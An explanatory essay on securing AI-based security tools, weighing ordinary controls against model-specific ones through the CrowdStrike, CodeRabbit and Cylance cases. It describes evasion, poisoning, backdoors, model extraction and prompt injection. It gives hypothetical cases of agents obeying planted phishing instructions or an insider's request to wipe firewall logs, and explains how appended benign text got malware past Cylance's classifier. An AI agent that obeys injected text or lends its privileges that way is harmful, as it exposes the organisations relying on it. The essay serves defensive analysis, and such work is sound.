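# Do AI-based security tools need their own security controls?

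## The claim, and what ordinary security practice covers

AI-based security tools are products that defend computer systems and rely at least partly on a trained model to make judgements. They include malware scanners, assistants that summarise logs for analysts, and programs that review code or probe networks for weaknesses. Organisations usually give these tools wide access, because detecting intruders requires monitoring whatever an intruder might touch. That access also makes the tools attractive targets. An attacker who defeats one may go undetected or gain the tool's privileges.

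Security engineers and officials disagree about how to protect AI-based security tools. Some consider these tools core infrastructure, meaning systems so privileged or so widely used that their failure endangers everything connected to them, and think the sound security practice already applied to such systems is enough. Others think a trained model needs its own controls because it gives attackers ways in that defenders using ordinary practice never had to handle.

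### Tools that classify, advise and act

The oldest of these products are classifiers. A classifier takes in a file, an email or a stretch of network traffic and judges whether it is malicious, usually by giving it a score and comparing that score with a cut-off. Conventional software then blocks the item or lets it through. The *Issue Brief* on cyber defence from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, says that predictive models have been used for malware detection and traffic analysis for decades.

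Other tools give advice, using a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, to turn logs, alerts or forensic evidence into a summary, a ranking or a suggested next step. The Frontier Model Forum's examples include alert triage, memory dump analysis and recommendations for removing an intruder. The Forum says people still make the important decisions, with alerts going to a security team and staff verifying changes to access rights before making them.

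Tools that act take some of those steps themselves. They are built on agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run commands, edit code or query a network. The forum's example is PentestGPT, a research system that runs the tools used in penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), interprets their output and proposes the next move. Such tools have since become commercial products. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026), a briefing for heads of corporate security, recommends Anthropic's Claude Code Security and OpenAI's Codex Security, and advises firms to have a language model review all new code before they merge it.

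Real products can fit more than one of these categories. A classifier that triggers an automatic quarantine is also a tool that acts, at least for the owner of the quarantined machine. The categories are still useful because each kind of tool does different harm when it is fooled. A classifier misses an attack or blocks legitimate work, an adviser misleads a person who may still notice the error, and an agent does the damage directly.

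### What ordinary practice already requires

In 2021, the United States government gave "ordinary practice" a fairly exact meaning. After attackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds network-management software, an executive order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes technical standards, to define "critical software" and say how agencies should protect it. NIST's definition, published that June, covers any software that has at least one of five attributes or directly depends on software that does. The attributes are running with elevated privilege or managing privileges; having direct or privileged access to networks or computing resources; controlling access to data or industrial equipment; performing a function critical to trust; and operating outside normal trust boundaries with privileged access.

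Security products qualify as critical almost by definition, and NIST's first list of covered categories included several, such as endpoint security (software that guards individual computers), network protection and remote scanning. The definition doesn't depend on how a product reaches its results, so a malware scanner with administrator rights counts as critical whether a programmer wrote its rules or training produced them.

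In July 2021 NIST followed with measures, grouped under five objectives, for organisations that use critical software. The right-hand column below shows how each objective applies to an AI-based tool.

| Objective | Typical measures | Effect on an AI-based security tool |
|---|---|---|
| Keep out unauthorised users and services | Phishing-resistant login, a separate identity for each service, network segmentation | A stranger cannot open the console and switch detection off |
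| Protect the data the software uses | Data inventory, fine-grained access limits, encryption, rehearsed recovery from backups | A stranger cannot rewrite stored logs |
| Maintain the software and its platform | Software inventory, prompt patching, controlled configuration | Known faults in the tool's code close quickly |
| Detect incidents, respond and recover | Logging, continuous monitoring, trained responders | Staff can see what the tool did and undo it |
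| Improve what people do | Training for users and administrators | Operators know what the tool may and may not do |

The list draws on two ideas, least privilege and isolation. Least privilege means giving a program or person only the access its task requires. Isolation means limiting what a program can reach if it goes wrong, for instance by running it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment. The list addresses the organisations that run the software. Buyers of privileged software could already expect vendors to test it before release, protect their build systems, and send updates to a few machines before sending them to all.

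Many of these controls can limit the damage from a flaw that the people who set them up know nothing about, which matters a great deal for the dispute. The Cloud Security Alliance gives an example from Log4j, a widely used logging library in which researchers found a serious flaw in 2021. According to the briefing, egress filtering, which blocks outgoing connections that a server has no need to make, stopped every public exploit of the flaw. The briefing offers no data for this sweeping claim, but the mechanism is sound. The typical exploit made the victim's server fetch code from a machine the attacker controlled. A server that could not connect outward could not fetch the code, even if its administrator had set the filter years earlier without having heard of Log4j.

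### The argument and its supporters

With its premises separated, the case against dedicated controls runs as follows.

1. A security tool is privileged software, whether or not it contains a trained model.
2. Known controls protect privileged software.
3. Those controls limit who can reach the tool, who can change it and how much damage it can do, however the tool computes its results.
4. An organisation that applies them to an AI-based tool therefore needs nothing more.

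Much of this has official backing. In 2023, Lai and Spring of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that "AI is a type of software system." They wanted AI developers to follow the same practices as other software makers, from using vulnerability identifiers to safely handling model files, which can carry hostile code. Heather Adkins, then vice president of security engineering at Google, said on a conference panel covered in Decipher's *AI Security ‘Is a Software Problem’* that "AI is just software." She thought that thirty years of techniques carried over to AI, and that machine learning had been part of ordinary systems for a long time.

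The most careful version comes from law and policy. Andrew Grotto and two other colleagues of Dempsey's told NIST that policymakers should treat AI risks as extensions of other digital risks "unless proven otherwise". Dempsey (2021) adopted this position in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the national-security publication Lawfare about a paper he had written with Grotto. The position places the burden of proof on anyone who says AI risks are different, so it is clearer than "AI is just software" about what evidence would change the answer.

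None of these people goes as far as the fourth line of the argument. Dempsey wanted cybersecurity policies to name the unique vulnerabilities of AI, partly because staff might otherwise assume that existing rules left AI out. Lai and Spring accept that some AI-specific problems remain after a developer has done all the standard engineering, such as an input crafted to make a model misclassify it. They mostly argue about what to protect first. An attacker who wants to change a model's output can craft such an input, but can also break into the server and change the output there, and attackers have plenty of practice breaking into servers with known unpatched holes. Protecting the model first would leave that easier route open. This is a good reason to start with ordinary controls, but an organisation that has them in place still has to consider how to protect the model itself.

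The newest official statement, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), also advises organisations to handle AI security within established frameworks, not as a separate discipline, while strengthening AI-specific practices alongside established controls. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies warn that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents, and they would confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks for now. A security agent can hardly meet that condition, given the privileges it needs to be useful.

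CISA (2026) announced that guidance on 1 May 2026. On the same day, the Cloud Security Alliance released the final version of a briefing that had circulated in draft in April, and it flatly stated the contrary view: "Agents are not covered by existing controls." Its contributors had become convinced that defenders needed agents of their own to keep pace with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws largely unaided. The alliance advises firms to begin requiring agents across their security functions "this week" and to begin defending those agents "this month". In the briefing's risk register, it rates privileged, poorly managed agents as a critical risk, arguing that they are insecure by default and that attackers already concentrate on them.

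The briefing's remedies are less radical than that sentence suggests. The Cloud Security Alliance asks firms to define an agent's scope, limit how far damage can spread, decide when the agent must hand a matter to a person, and keep a way for people to override it. An administrator of any privileged system would recognise most of this. "Not covered" may therefore mean only that few firms have yet applied the controls they already have, which would be a failure of practice and no objection to the claim. The Alliance also places the most consequential failures in the agent's harness (the prompts, tool definitions and retrieval steps that surround the model) and asks firms to audit it as strictly as permissions. This is harder to fit into ordinary security practice, because text that steers a model has no close counterpart in conventional software.

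### How a trained model differs from written rules

Suppose a programmer writes a rule that flags any program encrypting more than a hundred documents in a minute. The rule may be poor, but anyone can read it, predict which programs it will flag, and correct it by changing a line. A learned component is a part of the tool whose behaviour comes instead from fitting to data. For a malware classifier, the developer turns each file into a list of numbers, x, that records properties such as its size and the functions it calls. The model computes a score f(x, w), where w is the model's weights, often millions of adjustable numbers. Training searches for the w that gives the smallest average error on a large set of files that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The product then blocks any file whose score exceeds a threshold t.

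The classifier learns an approximate distinction between harmful and harmless files from the examples its developers happened to have. Nobody wrote that distinction down as rules, so a mistake can't be traced to a single line of code. If the classifier passes a dangerous file, the developers can retrain it with that file included, but retraining may also change its verdicts on files it previously classified correctly.

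An attacker can target each part of this arrangement. Evasion means changing an input, but not the model, so that the model misjudges it. The attacker looks for a file x′ that does the same harm as x but scores below t. Data poisoning means planting examples in the training data so that training produces weights the attacker prefers. Poisoning can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Model extraction means building a working copy of a model by observing its outputs, which lets an attacker, among other things, rehearse evasion in private. Prompt injection means placing text in material a language model processes so that the model follows it as an instruction. This problem is hard to fix because the model receives the operator's instructions and the material under examination as a single sequence of text.

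In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace the attacks to the "statistical, data-based nature" of these systems and count them as additions to the threats that traditional software faces. They classify the attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. They also caution that an attack's impact may depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model. NIST's 2021 measures do not mention AI systems, but they may still stop some of these attacks.

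### The premise in doubt

Few people would dispute that security tools are privileged software or that known controls protect privileged software reasonably well. The argument's weak point is the assumption that these controls work regardless of how a tool computes its results. This assumption holds for Log4j and for most faults in conventional code, but it is much more doubtful when an attack arrives through the data the tool is meant to examine.

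Strong login rules control who can use a scanner's console, but the scanner still has to examine files from strangers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an email-monitoring agent that downloads malware because a phishing message contained instructions to do so. The sender needed only the agent's email address, not an account or a stolen password.

Limits on change have a similar gap. An integrity check compares the installed model with the one the vendor shipped, so it can't detect a successful evasion, which leaves the model unchanged. Poisoning does alter the model, but it can happen during the vendor's own training run, and customers then receive the corrupted version with a valid signature. NIST's measures protect the data a tool uses against unauthorised alteration, but a hostile file submitted for scanning hasn't been altered, because its author wrote it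 that way.

Limits on damage work better, at least for tools that take actions. An agent without permission to delete backups cannot delete them, whatever text it has processed. The same limits do little for a classifier, because the harm comes from labeling a malicious file "harmless", and the classifier must have permission to label files.

Defenders of the claim have two replies. One is that conventional software also takes in hostile data, and programmers handle it with input validation, which means rejecting anything that does not fit the expected format. Lai and Spring find the two problems similar in concept but different in practice. The difference seems to be that validation needs a description of acceptable input. An evasive file is a well-formed program, and the only thing wrong with it is what it does when it runs, which the classifier was meant to find out.

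The other, stronger reply is that no detector has ever caught everything. Malware writers were altering their programs to evade hand-written signatures long before vendors turned to machine learning, and the security profession responded with defence in depth, which uses several layers so that one catches what another misses. On this reasoning, a fooled model is one more missed detection, which the standard design already allows for. How well this works depends on whether the layers fail independently. According to Dempsey, perhaps the most frightening finding in the field is that an exploit developed against one model may work against others. If the email filter, the endpoint scanner and the log assistant all rely on trained models, a single trick might get past more than one of them, leaving the owner with fewer effective layers than planned. Whether this happens in deployed products is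 an empirical question.

### Sorting the cases

Incidents and experiments can supply that evidence if we ask the same questions about each: what did the attacker attack, which control would have prevented or limited the harm, and what kind of control is it? An ordinary control is a safeguard already expected for privileged conventional software, such as least privilege, isolation, patching, staged updates or logging. An adapted control is an ordinary control that the operator must apply differently because the tool contains a learned component. For example, logs of an agent's commands should also include the text the model was processing when it issued them, because the commands are hard to interpret without it. A dedicated control is a safeguard that would have no purpose if the tool contained no learned component. One example is testing a model with adversarial inputs, which means searching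 for small changes that push its score across the threshold.

A convenient way to classify a control is to imagine the same product with hand-written rules in place of the model. The control is ordinary if it would do the same work in the same form, and dedicated if it would have nothing to do.

A hypothetical case from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners shows why we should ask whether ordinary controls would have stopped an attack before drawing conclusions about AI. An organisation sets up an agent to install patches and gives it write access across the file system. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The insider exploited the model's readiness to follow a loosely worded request. Yet two old rules, denying a patching tool write access to firewall logs and checking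 the authority of whoever makes a request, would have prevented the loss. Engineers have long called this pattern, in which a trusted program lends its privileges to someone who lacks them, the confused deputy. The case supports the claim that ordinary security practice covers such attacks, even when the attacker simply makes a request in English. Neither rule would have helped if the insider had instead disguised a malicious file to get it past a classifier.

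Testing the claim requires a baseline of ordinary security practice that was fixed before the cases were examined. Cybersecurity absorbs new techniques all the time, so a supporter of the claim could call each new safeguard for models good practice. No incident could then count against the claim, which would mean only that people should do whatever turns out to be necessary. A vendor can just as easily do the opposite and sell network segmentation as "AI security" because the machine behind the firewall runs a model. NIST's 2021 measures and the vendor practices of the same period make a usable baseline, since they describe how a careful organisation should have protected its privileged software for reasons unrelated to machine learning. NIST's later control overlays for AI systems fall outside that baseline until someone shows that their contents were already in it.

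The advice to keep AI security inside existing frameworks is also compatible with this distinction, because it concerns which team and process should own a control. Fuzzing, the practice of feeding a program malformed data until something breaks, was routine well before 2021, and a security team might reasonably assign adversarial testing of its malware classifier to the engineers who already do the fuzzing. The work would still differ, because a fuzzer watches for crashes and memory errors, and a classifier that passes a disguised piece of malware produces neither. The engineers would have to start with files they know are harmful, alter them without breaking them, and compare each verdict with the truth. Adversarial testing is therefore a dedicated control, regardless of which team's budget pays for it.

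## Ordinary software faults at CrowdStrike (2024) and CodeRabbit (2025)

Two failures strongly support the view that ordinary practice is enough. Both involved products that contain trained models, but came from the conventional code around those models. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers with a faulty update. Six months later a researcher ran his own code on a server belonging to CodeRabbit, whose product uses language models to review code, and obtained keys to its customers' source code.

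### How a missing value crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, installs a program called a sensor on each computer it protects. The sensor contains trained models, but it also compares activity on the computer with rules that CrowdStrike's engineers write by hand. The company sends out these rules, called Rapid Response Content, from the cloud in separate files, so it can react to a new attack technique without releasing a new sensor.

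CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a sensor version released in February 2024. It added a type of rule for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, a Windows mechanism for passing data between programs. The rule type's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor code that ran the rules supplied only 20 values.

For almost five months the mismatch did no harm, because every rule of this type, including CrowdStrike's test rules, had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. The new rule type passed its automated tests and a stress test in March, and the four rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers in March and April worked as intended.

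At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a comparison with the 21st value. The company's checking program, the Content Validator, approved both because it was built on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values. On customers' machines, the sensor held a list of only 20 memory addresses. To get the 21st, it read past the end of the list (an out-of-bounds read) and treated the data there as an address. That address did not point to valid memory, and because this part of the sensor ran inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, trying to read from it crashed Windows itself.

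CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27, after 78 minutes. This protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had. ilsoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* reports that affected computers restarted repeatedly. Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was widespread despite this small share because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. By CrowdStrike's own count, about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online ten days after the update.

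Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) examined crash reports from affected machines and confirmed the out-of-bounds read in CrowdStrike's driver. Microsoft did not trace how the rule file had led to it, so the explanation about 21 fields and 20 values relies on CrowdStrike's own analysis. But CrowdStrike did publish the memory contents of a crashed machine, which show 20 valid addresses followed by an invalid one.

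### Why the trained models played no part

CrowdStrike describes Rapid Response Content as "separate and distinct" from the sensor's AI. The company sells AI-based detection, so it has an obvious interest in saying this, but the way the fault occurred supports the claim. The fault involved a rule that engineers wrote, a pattern-matching engine that interpreted it, and ordinary C++ code that read past the end of a list, none of which came from training.

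CrowdStrike released its models more carefully than its rules. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the models ship with the sensor's code as part of a full release. CrowdStrike's own staff run each release first, followed by early adopters, before it becomes generally available. Customers can also choose to stay one or two versions behind. None of this applied to the rules, which shipped as Rapid Response Content. An administrator who had chosen to keep an older sensor still received the July rules immediately, provided the sensor was recent enough to include the new rule type.

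CrowdStrike accurately classed the rules as configuration data rather than code, but the data still determined what highly privileged code would do next. A trained model is also mostly a file of numbers that other code loads. A vendor of AI-based tools would take the same risk if it treated new weights as a routine data update and sent them to every customer at once.

### The controls that were missing

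The most basic missing control was a bounds check, which confirms that a position is within a list before the program reads it. This check could have let the sensor reject the faulty rule and keep running. CrowdStrike added one on 25 July. It also wrote a check that compares the two field counts when the sensor is built, and had a first version ready on the day of the outage.

The company also had not tested each new rule in the sensor software that would run it. The Content Validator checked rules only against the written definition, so it could not detect that the sensor supplied one value too few. Loading the July rule into a sensor on a test machine would have exposed the problem as soon as Windows reported any activity on a named pipe. CrowdStrike now tests every new rule this way, and tests each field with something other than a wildcard.

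Finally, CrowdStrike did not use a staged release, in which an update goes first to a small group of machines and then to others only if the first group stays healthy. It now sends new rules to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each.

The vendor was responsible for applying all these controls. The measures that NIST published in 2021 for users of critical software would not have prevented the crash, although organisations that had practised recovery would have had shorter outages. An organisation could have protected Falcon as it did the rest of its core infrastructure and still had its computers crash. The claim that ordinary practice is enough must therefore cover the vendor's practice as well as the buyer's. CrowdStrike has since given buyers some of this control by letting them choose when and where to deploy new rules.

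### What staged release is worth

Suppose a vendor has 10 million machines online and sends an update that crashes every machine it reaches. If the vendor sends it to 1% of them first and halts the release there, 100,000 machines crash instead of 10 million. Applied to Microsoft's estimate for July 2024, the same staged release would have reduced the number of affected devices from 8.5 million to 85,000.

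That calculation assumes that the vendor notices the fault. Let N be the size of the fleet, f the share of machines in the first group, and q the probability that the vendor detects the fault before sending the update to everyone else. The expected number of machines harmed is then

N × [f + (1 − q)(1 − f)].

The first term inside the brackets is the group that receives the update whether or not the vendor catches the fault. The second is the rest of the fleet, multiplied by the chance that the vendor misses the fault.

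| Method of release | Chance of detecting the fault in the first group | Expected number of machines harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at once | No first group | 10,000,000 |
| 1% first | 100% | 100,000 |
| 1% first | 90% | 1,090,000 |
| 1% first | 50% | 5,050,000 |
| 1% first | 0% | 10,000,000 |

Once the first group is small, improving detection reduces harm far more than shrinking the group further. An intermediate stage also helps. If the vendor releases to 1%, then 10%, then everyone, and has an independent 90% chance of catching the fault at each of the first two stages, the expected number harmed falls from 1.09 million to 280,000. This reduction depends on the chances being independent, and a type of fault that the vendor's monitoring cannot detect at 1% will probably escape it at 10% as well.

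For the July fault, q would have been close to 1, because affected machines crashed soon after receiving the file and then stopped reporting to the vendor. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the update when the whole fleet was failing, so a pause of a few hours after updating the first group would probably have been long enough to catch the fault.

Vendors send detection rules out quickly because a machine lacks a new rule's protection until the rule arrives. When an attack is already spreading, deciding whether to delay a rule could be difficult. CrowdStrike did not face that difficulty in July 2024, because it released the update to gather data on possible new attack techniques and could have waited until the afternoon with little harm.

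The same method can protect customers from only some kinds of bad model. CrowdStrike lists crashes, surges in false alarms and performance problems as the failures that staging should catch, and the vendor can see signs of all of these. A new model that no longer recognises one family of malware produces no such signs, because the malware just runs, and q may be near zero. To catch that failure before release, a vendor has to test each new model on a large collection of files already known to be malicious or harmless. Hand-written rules need such tests too, but theirs can be narrower, because retraining a model can also change verdicts that were correct before. Staged release is therefore an adapted control for model updates, since it works only with broader testing than a rule change would need.

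### Privilege and reach

An out-of-bounds read is a common programming error, and in most applications it would close one program. Falcon's error stopped entire computers because the code was running in the kernel. According to Microsoft, security vendors work there because kernel code can observe the whole system and start early enough to catch malware that loads before ordinary programs do. Running in the kernel also makes the product harder to switch off, even for an intruder with administrator rights, and can make it faster. But kernel code cannot fail and restart as an ordinary application can.

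CrowdStrike's kernel access was not unusual. *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change* (2024), published after the outage by its competitor Sophos, says that Sophos' own Windows product used five kernel drivers and defends that access as necessary for the protection customers expect. CrowdStrike's kernel access determined how badly each machine failed, and the product's popularity determined how many failed together, but neither depended on whether the product contained a trained model.

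Microsoft recommended that vendors keep only a small part of a product in the kernel, to collect data and enforce decisions. The code that interprets rule files and manages updates can run in user mode, where ordinary applications run and Windows can restart whatever fails. This applies least privilege within a single product. If CrowdStrike's rule interpreter had run in user mode, the same mistake would probably have interrupted protection without crashing Windows.

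Microsoft has since changed its terms for security vendors. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) requires members of its partner programme to release security updates in stages and with monitoring. David Weston, a Microsoft vice president, said in CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* that a vendor that cannot meet the resilience requirements cannot be a partner. Microsoft also sells security products, so it is setting conditions for its competitors, but these conditions match the controls whose absence made the July outage so large.

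Microsoft's *What's next* announced the general availability of the Windows endpoint security platform, an alternative to kernel access, on 17 November 2026, more than two years after the outage. The platform lets security products work from user mode while Windows handles the most delicate operations. OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* reports that CrowdStrike, Sophos and several other vendors helped develop it. Vendors will not all abandon their kernel drivers at once, and a security product in user mode can still hang or apply the wrong rules, according to ilsoftware.it. Moving a product out of the kernel makes its crashes less harmful but does not make its decisions more accurate. If it can ask Windows to block programs, it can still block the wrong one.

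### CodeRabbit's unprotected analysis program

CodeRabbit reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. It uses language models to examine the changed code and posts comments for the developers, including warnings about security flaws. It also runs dozens of conventional analysis programs, which check code against written rules.

One of these programs, RuboCop, checks Ruby code and can run extra code supplied by the project it is checking. This is useful to developers checking their own work, but risky for a service that accepts projects from anyone who signs up for a trial. CodeRabbit had a sandbox for such programs, but RuboCop was running outside it, on a production server.

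*How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes how Nils Amiet, a researcher at the firm Kudelski Security, submitted a project of his own and got his code to run on CodeRabbit's server. The code could read the secrets that the company had given to its review software, including database credentials, keys for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and the private key CodeRabbit used to identify itself to GitHub, the site where many of its customers keep their code.

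Anyone with the GitHub key could act as CodeRabbit in every GitHub repository (a project's store of code and its history) that customers had let the product access. The product had more than 80,000 installations on GitHub, and one installation can cover many repositories. Amiet cites CodeRabbit's website for a total of 1 million repositories, but adds that this probably includes some on other platforms, so the GitHub key alone may have given access to fewer.

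An attacker could have copied private code or replaced a project's downloadable files with malware, which would then have reached the project's users. Amiet only tried the key on a few installations, confirmed that it gave access to CodeRabbit's own private repositories, and reported the flaw.

CodeRabbit's language model performed well throughout. While the server was running Amiet's code, the product posted a comment on his pull request correctly warning of a critical security risk. The warning had no effect because the server's handling of the code did not depend on the model's verdict. Making it depend on that verdict would have been a weak fix, since the server would then have been safe only if the model recognised every hostile submission. A sandbox limits the damage even if nobody recognises the attack.

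### Repair and reply

Amiet reported the flaw on 24 January 2025. CodeRabbit's chief executive says in *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that staff disabled RuboCop within one hour, replaced the exposed secrets within three, and moved RuboCop into the sandbox within twelve. Amiet writes that CodeRabbit confirmed the fix to him on 30 January. The two accounts are compatible, since the company may have finished the work several days before telling him.

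CodeRabbit's chief executive called the fault "an oversight on our part" and accepted full responsibility. The company reviewed all its services, found nothing else running outside the sandbox, and added automatic checks that stop staff from deploying a service outside it. He also reported that the company's investigation had found no evidence of access to customer data, though he headed his statement with the stronger claim that nobody had accessed any. Outsiders can't check that claim without seeing the company's logs.

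Amiet recommends more than restoring the sandbox. He would assume that hostile code will sometimes run, because CodeRabbit supports dozens of outside programs and an update to any of them might give attackers a new way to run code. He would give the analysis programs only the information they need and none of the company's secrets. He would also block their network access unless their work requires it, so that stolen data is harder to send out. The same kind of outbound filtering protected some servers from the Log4j flaw.

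Tighter permissions on GitHub would also have helped. Posting a review requires permission to read code and write comments, but CodeRabbit's key also allowed changes to the code. Some of the product's features may have needed this. With read-only access to code, a stolen key would still have exposed private projects, but the thief could not have used it to put malware into them. CodeRabbit already lacked permission to edit the files that define a project's automated build and release steps, so an attacker could not have altered those directly.

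Amiet wrote in August 2025 that vendors other than CodeRabbit had never replied when he contacted them and that their products were still vulnerable. *How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) describes a similar exposure at another AI code reviewer, where Amiet ran code on the company's server and obtained an administrator key to its cloud account. He blames a race to market in which companies put speed ahead of security. If he is right, the popularity of AI products makes ordinary faults more common but doesn't change how to fix them.

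### Which kind of control was missing

The CrowdStrike failure involved no attacker, and the researcher in the CodeRabbit case targeted the server, not the model. Replacing the trained models with hand-written rules would have prevented neither failure. CrowdStrike's faulty component already consisted of hand-written rules. Without language models, CodeRabbit would still have run RuboCop in the same place and exposed the same GitHub key, although it would have had no model keys to expose.

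| Missing control | What it would have done | Kind of control in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds check in CrowdStrike's sensor | Let the sensor reject the faulty rule and keep running | Ordinary |
| Testing each rule in a real sensor | Crashed a test machine before any customer's | Ordinary |
| Staged release of rules | Confined the crashes to a small first group | Ordinary |
| Sandbox around RuboCop | Kept hostile code away from the production server | Ordinary |
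| Withholding secrets from analysis programs | Left the hostile code with no keys to steal | Ordinary |
| Filtering of outbound connections | Made stolen secrets harder to send out | Ordinary |

Both companies already used the most important of these controls elsewhere. CrowdStrike staged its sensor releases but not its rules, and CodeRabbit ran its other analysis programs in a sandbox but left RuboCop on the production server. They needed to apply familiar controls consistently. A dedicated AI control, such as adversarial testing of their models, would have prevented neither failure. This supports Lai and Spring's advice to deal with conventional weaknesses first.

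These incidents do not show that ordinary controls are sufficient, because the trained model did not go wrong in either one. CrowdStrike's models had no role in the July 2024 failure, and CodeRabbit's model gave the right answer. More incidents of this kind would not support the claim either. Supporting it would take cases in which the model itself goes wrong and ordinary controls still prevent or contain the harm.

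Conventional faults may also be overrepresented in the public record. Millions of crashed computers attract attention within minutes, and a researcher who obtains a private key can demonstrate that it works. But when a classifier lets malware through, the victim may never learn that the classifier examined the file, and an investigator may blame the malware alone for the loss.

CodeRabbit's repairs also do not stop an attacker from misleading its AI reviewer. Suppose the company runs every analysis program in a sandbox, gives none of them any secrets and blocks their network access. An attacker then submits a change containing a security hole, written so that the language model labels it safe. These controls keep the company's keys secret, but a developer who trusts the review may still add the hole to the project.

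## How outsiders defeated the Cylance and Proofpoint classifiers in 2019

The trained models at CrowdStrike and CodeRabbit did not fail, but in 2019 outsiders deliberately made two other models fail. One group got Cylance's antivirus product to pass hundreds of known malicious files as safe. Another copied part of Proofpoint's spam filter by collecting the scores it attached to emails. Neither group needed to steal a password, exploit a programming error or change the model.

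### How harmless text changed Cylance's verdict

CylancePROTECT was an antivirus product from Cylance, which BlackBerry had just bought for $1.4 billion. The product used a neural network, a model made of layers of simple calculations, to decide whether a program was malicious. Other antivirus companies used machine learning, but Cylance relied on it more heavily. Ryan Permeh, the company's chief scientist, said in Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) that the model took precedence over the product's signatures and hand-written rules.

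*Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, reverse-engineered Cylance's malware detection product. The software converted each program's properties, such as its sections and the pieces of text inside it, into about 7,000 numbers. A neural network reduced these to a single score, which the product's log showed on a scale from -1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). Cylance shipped the whole model to every customer, so anyone who bought the product could privately score any number of files.

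The researchers found that many of the 7,000 numbers depended only on which pieces of text a file contained. Text is easy to add, and adding text that a program never uses doesn't change what the program does. They copied text from a harmless commercial program and attached it to malware. The score for Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool, rose from -852 to +999. According to Vice, the score for WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, rose from -1,000 to +545.

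The change worked on all ten of the most common types of malware for May 2019. Skylight then tried it on 384 malicious files from online collections, and a strengthened version got 340 of them (88.54%) marked as harmless. Early press reports gave slightly lower figures, such as the success rate of over 83% in SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*. Cylance's internal tests found a rate of only 50%, but an attacker needs just one altered file that works and would not have to try many at that rate.

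Cylance and Skylight disagreed about how much of the product had failed. Skylight called its method a universal bypass. BlackBerry Cylance (2019) replied that the method defeated one anti-malware component in certain circumstances, and that the product had other protections, including memory defence and script control. Skylight had also run altered files on virtual machines with the product switched on, and nothing stopped them. Its account doesn't include the number of files it ran, so the test shows that the other protections could fail, but not how often.

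### Why the addition worked

A toy classifier makes the principle clear. Suppose a file's malicious features add 6 to its score, each harmless feature subtracts 0.5, and the product flags any file that scores above 0. With n harmless features the score is

S = 6 − 0.5n.

An unaltered piece of malware scores 6. Adding twelve harmless features brings the score to 0, and a thirteenth brings it to -0.5, which is below the cut-off. The malicious features still contribute 6, but the harmless ones now outweigh them. Cylance's network was more complicated than a sum, and its scale ran in the opposite direction, but harmless features could outweigh malicious ones there too. A human analyst who found code for stealing passwords would still consider the file malicious even if it also contained dialogue from a video game.

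One obvious fix is to limit how much the harmless features can subtract from the score. With a cap of 4, the malware can never score below 2, however much text the attacker adds. But some legitimate programs share features with malware, and the classifier needs their harmless features to clear them. A legitimate program with suspicious features worth 5 and twelve harmless ones scores -1 without the cap and +1 with it, so the product would start blocking it.

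Cylance may have faced this trade-off. Skylight found that the product gave special treatment to a short list of program families, and guessed that Cylance had retrained its model after false alarms about them. Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight's chief executive, told Vice that the bias was there for a reason, and that removing it without losing accuracy couldn't be simple.

Hand-written rules can have a similar flaw, such as trusting any file that contains a certain phrase, but an engineer can find a bad rule by reading it. The Cylance classifier's bias toward certain text was spread across numbers set during training, so adversarial testing, a dedicated control, was the practical way to find it.

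### The repair and its limits

Skylight published its findings on 18 July 2019 without first warning Cylance. By 21 July the company had a patch, which it installed automatically on customers' machines. The patch added checks for tampering to the code that extracts features, adjusted the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The speed of the patch supports Permeh's prediction that retraining wouldn't take long.

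The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, issued a vulnerability note on the Cylance flaw on 1 August. The next day, in *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), CISA urged administrators to read the note and apply the patch. Because these were the ordinary channels for software flaws, an organisation with good patch management would have handled this one like any other.

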